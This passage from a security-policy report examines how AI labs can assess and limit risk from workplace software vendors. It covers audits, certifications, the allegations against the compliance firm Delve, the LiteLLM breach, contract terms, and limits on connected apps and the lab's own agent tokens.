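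Sampling can find common failures but is likely to miss rare ones. Cloudflare, for example, overlooked four of the thousands of credentials it had to replace in 2023. If there were 5,000 credentials, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of the four.

### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. *A Breakdown of the ISO 27001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes how a company gets certified. Tamura works for Schellman, which sells ISO 27001 audits.

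An auditor first reviews a company's policies and other documents, then returns to check whether the company follows them. A company with minor faults can still get its certificate if it corrects them and plans how to prevent them from recurring. The certificate lasts three years. In the two years after certification, the auditor comes back to test the management system and a sample of the controls.

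An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may cover only part of a company, according to DNV's *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone. Outside certification bodies do that, and ISO does not require them to have an accreditation body check their competence. A lab therefore needs to look at who issued a vendor's certificate and what it covers.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
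|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Design of the controls | Design and operation of the controls | How the company manages security, and the controls it has selected |
| Time | One date | A past period, often a year | Valid for three years, with yearly checks |
| What the customer gets | A report with an opinion | A report with an opinion and the result of each test | A certificate without test results |
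| What it may leave out | Other products, subcontractors | Other products, subcontractors | Any part of the company outside the stated scope |

Neither kind of audit measures how hard it would be for a capable intruder to read one customer's messages. An audit of Slack or Google also doesn't cover the apps a lab has connected, because the lab's staff approved them.

### Audited vendors that suffered breaches

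Microsoft's hosted email service and Okta had SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates when intruders got into their systems in 2023. LiteLLM also advertised both around the time of its March 2026 breach, according to TechInformed.

These cases prove that an audited vendor can have a serious breach, but not that audits are useless. Almost every vendor that sells to large companies has an audit report, so most breached vendors will have one too. Suppose 950 of 1,000 vendors have passed an audit and each has a 1 percent chance of a breach per year, compared with 2 percent for the other 50. On average, there would be 9.5 breaches a year among the audited vendors and one among the rest. About 90 percent of the breached vendors would have passed an audit, even though audited vendors were half as likely to be breached.

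A useful study would therefore compare breach rates between similar vendors with and without audits. It would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek audits.

Some evidence links security incidents to companies' answers on security questionnaires, the long forms that customers and insurers ask them to fill in. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims. Companies that said they hardened their systems, for example by removing unnecessary features and access, were about six times less likely to have had an incident. The companies assessed themselves, and hardening may partly be a sign of good overall management. But the result suggests that a few specific questions can be more informative than a general assurance that a vendor is secure.

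Questionnaires may now be less informative because software can fill them in for vendors, as the "Auto-Answer engine" in OneTrust's product does. A lab might learn more about how a vendor's staff actually work by talking to the vendor's engineers for an hour.

### The allegations against Delve

An audit is also of little use if the auditor doesn't do the work. In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve, a startup that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, accused it of faking much of the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave customers invented board minutes and records of tests that never took place, and wrote conclusions for auditors to sign. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a further allegation that conclusions were written before the end of the periods they were supposed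 to cover.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first offered a customer a SOC 2 report for $15,000. When the customer threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour.

Delve denied the central charge. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that its ready-made documents are templates for customers to edit. But it also says that customers get a draft report before the auditors test anything. This could be innocent if the draft contained only the system description, which the vendor is supposed to write, but it would be a serious problem if the draft contained the auditor's findings.

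Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He wrote that it was removing some audit firms, offering free repeat audits and stopping all automation that touched auditors' work. He also blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" by someone who, he said, bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stole its data. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the startup program Y Combinator removed Delve, and that one of the founders described this as "parting ways".

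The accuser is anonymous and admits adopting policies they knew were untrue. But Delve's changes are hard to explain if its auditors had been working properly. Delve's claim that an attacker stole internal data also implies that at least some of the leaked documents are real, although Kaushik says the posts mix them with fabrications. A lab can't settle the dispute from outside, but it can ask a vendor whether it used Delve and who audited it.

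### Delve and LiteLLM

TechCrunch reported on March 26, two days after the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. LiteLLM (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that its build system ran automatically and that attackers had already compromised. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that Delve's fake credentials led to the breach, but that is probably wrong about the cause.

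According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said the damage was worse because its build environment was shared, its credentials for publishing new versions did not expire, and it had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. A good auditor might have objected to the permanent credentials, but only if the audit covered the release system. A yearly audit could not have caught the attack itself, because attackers published the malicious version of Trivy on March 19 and the malicious LiteLLM packages five days later, and the LiteLLM packages were available for only about 40 minutes.

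LiteLLM then repeated its certification with a different compliance company, Vanta. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia promised independent auditors, and LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced the new report. It is more trustworthy than the old one if the allegations against Delve are true, but the fixes to LiteLLM's release system helped customers more.

Compliance software can also leak data. OneTrust's product can connect to GitHub, Google Workspace, Okta and Slack to collect evidence, so a vendor that uses it to prove its security may give another company access to its systems. DeepDelver's dispute with Delve began after customers were told by email that their confidential audit reports had been exposed through a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet.

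### Testing and monitoring vendors

A lab could learn more by hiring its own penetration testers. The most useful test would check whether someone with an account in one workspace, or with access to the systems of a connected app's maker, could read another customer's data. Vendors are often reluctant to allow this because other customers' messages are on the same machines. One compromise would be to create two test workspaces, fill one with invented research, and have the testers try to reach it from the other.

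A lab that insisted on security tests before buying software might find flaws like the ones Cathedral used, and find them before an attacker did. Few vendors would agree to such tests for a small customer, but a leading lab has more leverage because vendors value being able to name it as a customer.

Continuous monitoring gives a lab more recent information than an audit does. Rating companies such as Black Kite regularly scan vendors from the internet and can notice an unpatched server within days, but these scans can't detect a support engineer opening a customer's workspace. Software inside the vendor can check settings every day, but the vendor decides which results to share. The lab's own workspace logs are often better evidence, because they may show which accounts and apps read the lab's data.

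RAND's security levels require more than a current certificate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add supply-chain assurance at ISL3, the level meant to protect against criminal groups and industrial spies, and think labs could probably start on it now. At ISL4 and ISL5, they also divide the supply chain into compartments, presumably so that one dishonest or compromised supplier can expose only part of the lab's work. They advise labs that might eventually need those levels to plan supply-chain verification years ahead, and expect that some of the strictest measures may require the government's help.

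### Contract terms

Contracts can commit vendors to behavior that auditors only observe. OneTrust promises to tell customers about a security breach "without undue delay", but that phrase, which also appears in EU data protection law, leaves a lot of room for argument. Fireworks took 13 days to warn Notion after intruders reached its machines, and Mixpanel took 16 days after discovering its breach to give OpenAI the stolen dataset.

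A lab could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report breaches, including suspected ones, within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. If the contract covers only confirmed breaches, the vendor may wait until its investigators are certain. The deadline starts only when the vendor notices something, so even a strict one would not have shortened the months an intruder spent inside Salesloft's GitHub account.

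The lab can require a complete list of the vendor's subcontractors, advance notice of additions and a right to refuse them. It can also require the vendor to impose the same rules on its own suppliers. But a contract did not stop Fireworks from keeping Notion's data. A promise to delete data is much stronger if somebody checks, for example by searching the supplier's storage for a marked test document.

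To address the earlier example of the support engineer in China, the contract could allow only vendor employees in named countries to open the lab's workspace, and require the lab's approval for each session. This clause would not bind a foreign government, but an engineer without access could not hand over the lab's data. The vendor would have to enforce the clause in software, since its logs might not show that an approved employee in Seattle was following instructions from somebody abroad.

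If a vendor breaks its promises, the lab can sue, but vendors commonly limit what they owe to a year or two of the customer's fees. No ordinary software contract would cover the loss of a training recipe like the one in RAND's example, so these terms are useful mainly for influencing how the vendor behaves before a leak happens.

### What labs promise about security

The labs' 2025 safety frameworks focused on model weights and contained little about workplace software. Anthropic's policy required it to document how it would protect its models in partners' computing environments. OpenAI's framework included supply-chain security and independent security audits among the controls for its more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's framework matched its security levels to RAND's 2024 report on weights. California's SB 53 likewise requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased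 weights, but not how they secure algorithmic secrets.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the labs themselves. It gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance among possible priorities. The paper argues that states are targeting a few private labs, that no company can handle this threat alone, and that older security practices don't fully cover AI systems. For workplace software, auditing a lab would have a clear advantage over auditing its vendors separately, because the auditor could follow a research document through every product and app that holds a copy.

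Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI labs, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND had independent reviewers examine the work and told them about the conflict. Outside experts determined the ranking, and seventh place does little to promote Irregular's services. But standards for testing by simulated attackers, which Irregular also sells, came second in the separate ranking for cost-effectiveness.

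The experts ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance and audits seventh. These rules would set what an agent may read and do in other systems, which is also the main question about connected apps.

### Limits on connected apps

A lab can control its connected apps without waiting for vendors to improve, starting with an approved list. Google Workspace and Slack let administrators block any app they haven't reviewed, so an employee who clicks "allow" is refused or sends a request to the security team. This setting would probably have prevented the Vercel breach, because Vercel had not chosen to use Context.ai. It would not have prevented the Drift theft, because Drift's customers had approved the app.

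The lab can narrow the permissions of the apps it approves. In the example of the researcher's training schedule, the ticket bot needs to post updates in a few channels. If it can read only those channels, somebody who steals its token can't open her thread. Administrators often have to accept all the permissions an app requests or not use it, so how far the lab can narrow them depends partly on how carefully the app's maker designed it.

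Short-lived tokens offer limited protection. An app that works unattended usually holds an access token that expires within hours and a refresh token that it uses to get new ones. An expired access token found in an old support ticket is useless to a thief, but someone who takes over the app maker's servers can also steal the refresh token and use it to get new access tokens until somebody cancels it.

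Accepting an app's token only from the app maker's own internet addresses is more effective. Okta was a Drift customer in August 2025, and the intruder tried to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account. Okta reported that the attempt failed because it had restricted the addresses that could connect. This is unusually good evidence for a defense, because other customers lost data in the same campaign. The restriction would not stop an intruder who sent requests from the app maker's own servers.

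The workspace vendor can also limit how fast an app reads messages. In 2025 Slack limited new commercial apps sold outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. That is 21,600 messages a day, so copying an archive the size of Disney's through one such app would take more than five years. The limit does not apply to marketplace apps or to apps that customers build for themselves. It also offers little protection against a thief who knows what to look for, who might need only one request.

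Finally, the lab can remove apps that nobody uses. Forgotten accounts and credentials let intruders into both Cloudflare's self-hosted tools and Microsoft's staff email. The lab could, for example, disconnect any app that has made no requests for 60 days and let its owner ask for it back.

In the earlier invented example, five vendors and 30 connected apps could read research text, and each had a 0.2 percent yearly chance of exposing it, which made the total chance nearly 7 percent a year. If better audits somehow halved the risk at all 35 companies, the total would fall to 3.4 percent. Removing 20 of the apps would instead reduce it to 3 percent, and the lab could do that in an afternoon if nobody needed them.

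These limits address theft through connected apps, which an audit of the workspace vendor does not. They also prevent some mistakes by the customer, such as an employee approving an unknown product. They do nothing about a breach of Slack itself, a dishonest Slack engineer or a court order, though an audit may help a little with the first two.

The hardest app to limit is the lab's own AI agent, because the more it can read, the more useful it is. A lab could give the agent a separate token for each task that covers only the channels and documents the task needs and expires when the task ends. A stolen token would then expose only a small part of the workspace. But the lab would have to choose those channels and documents before the agent starts searching, and an employee who asks why a training run failed often doesn't know which channel has the answer.
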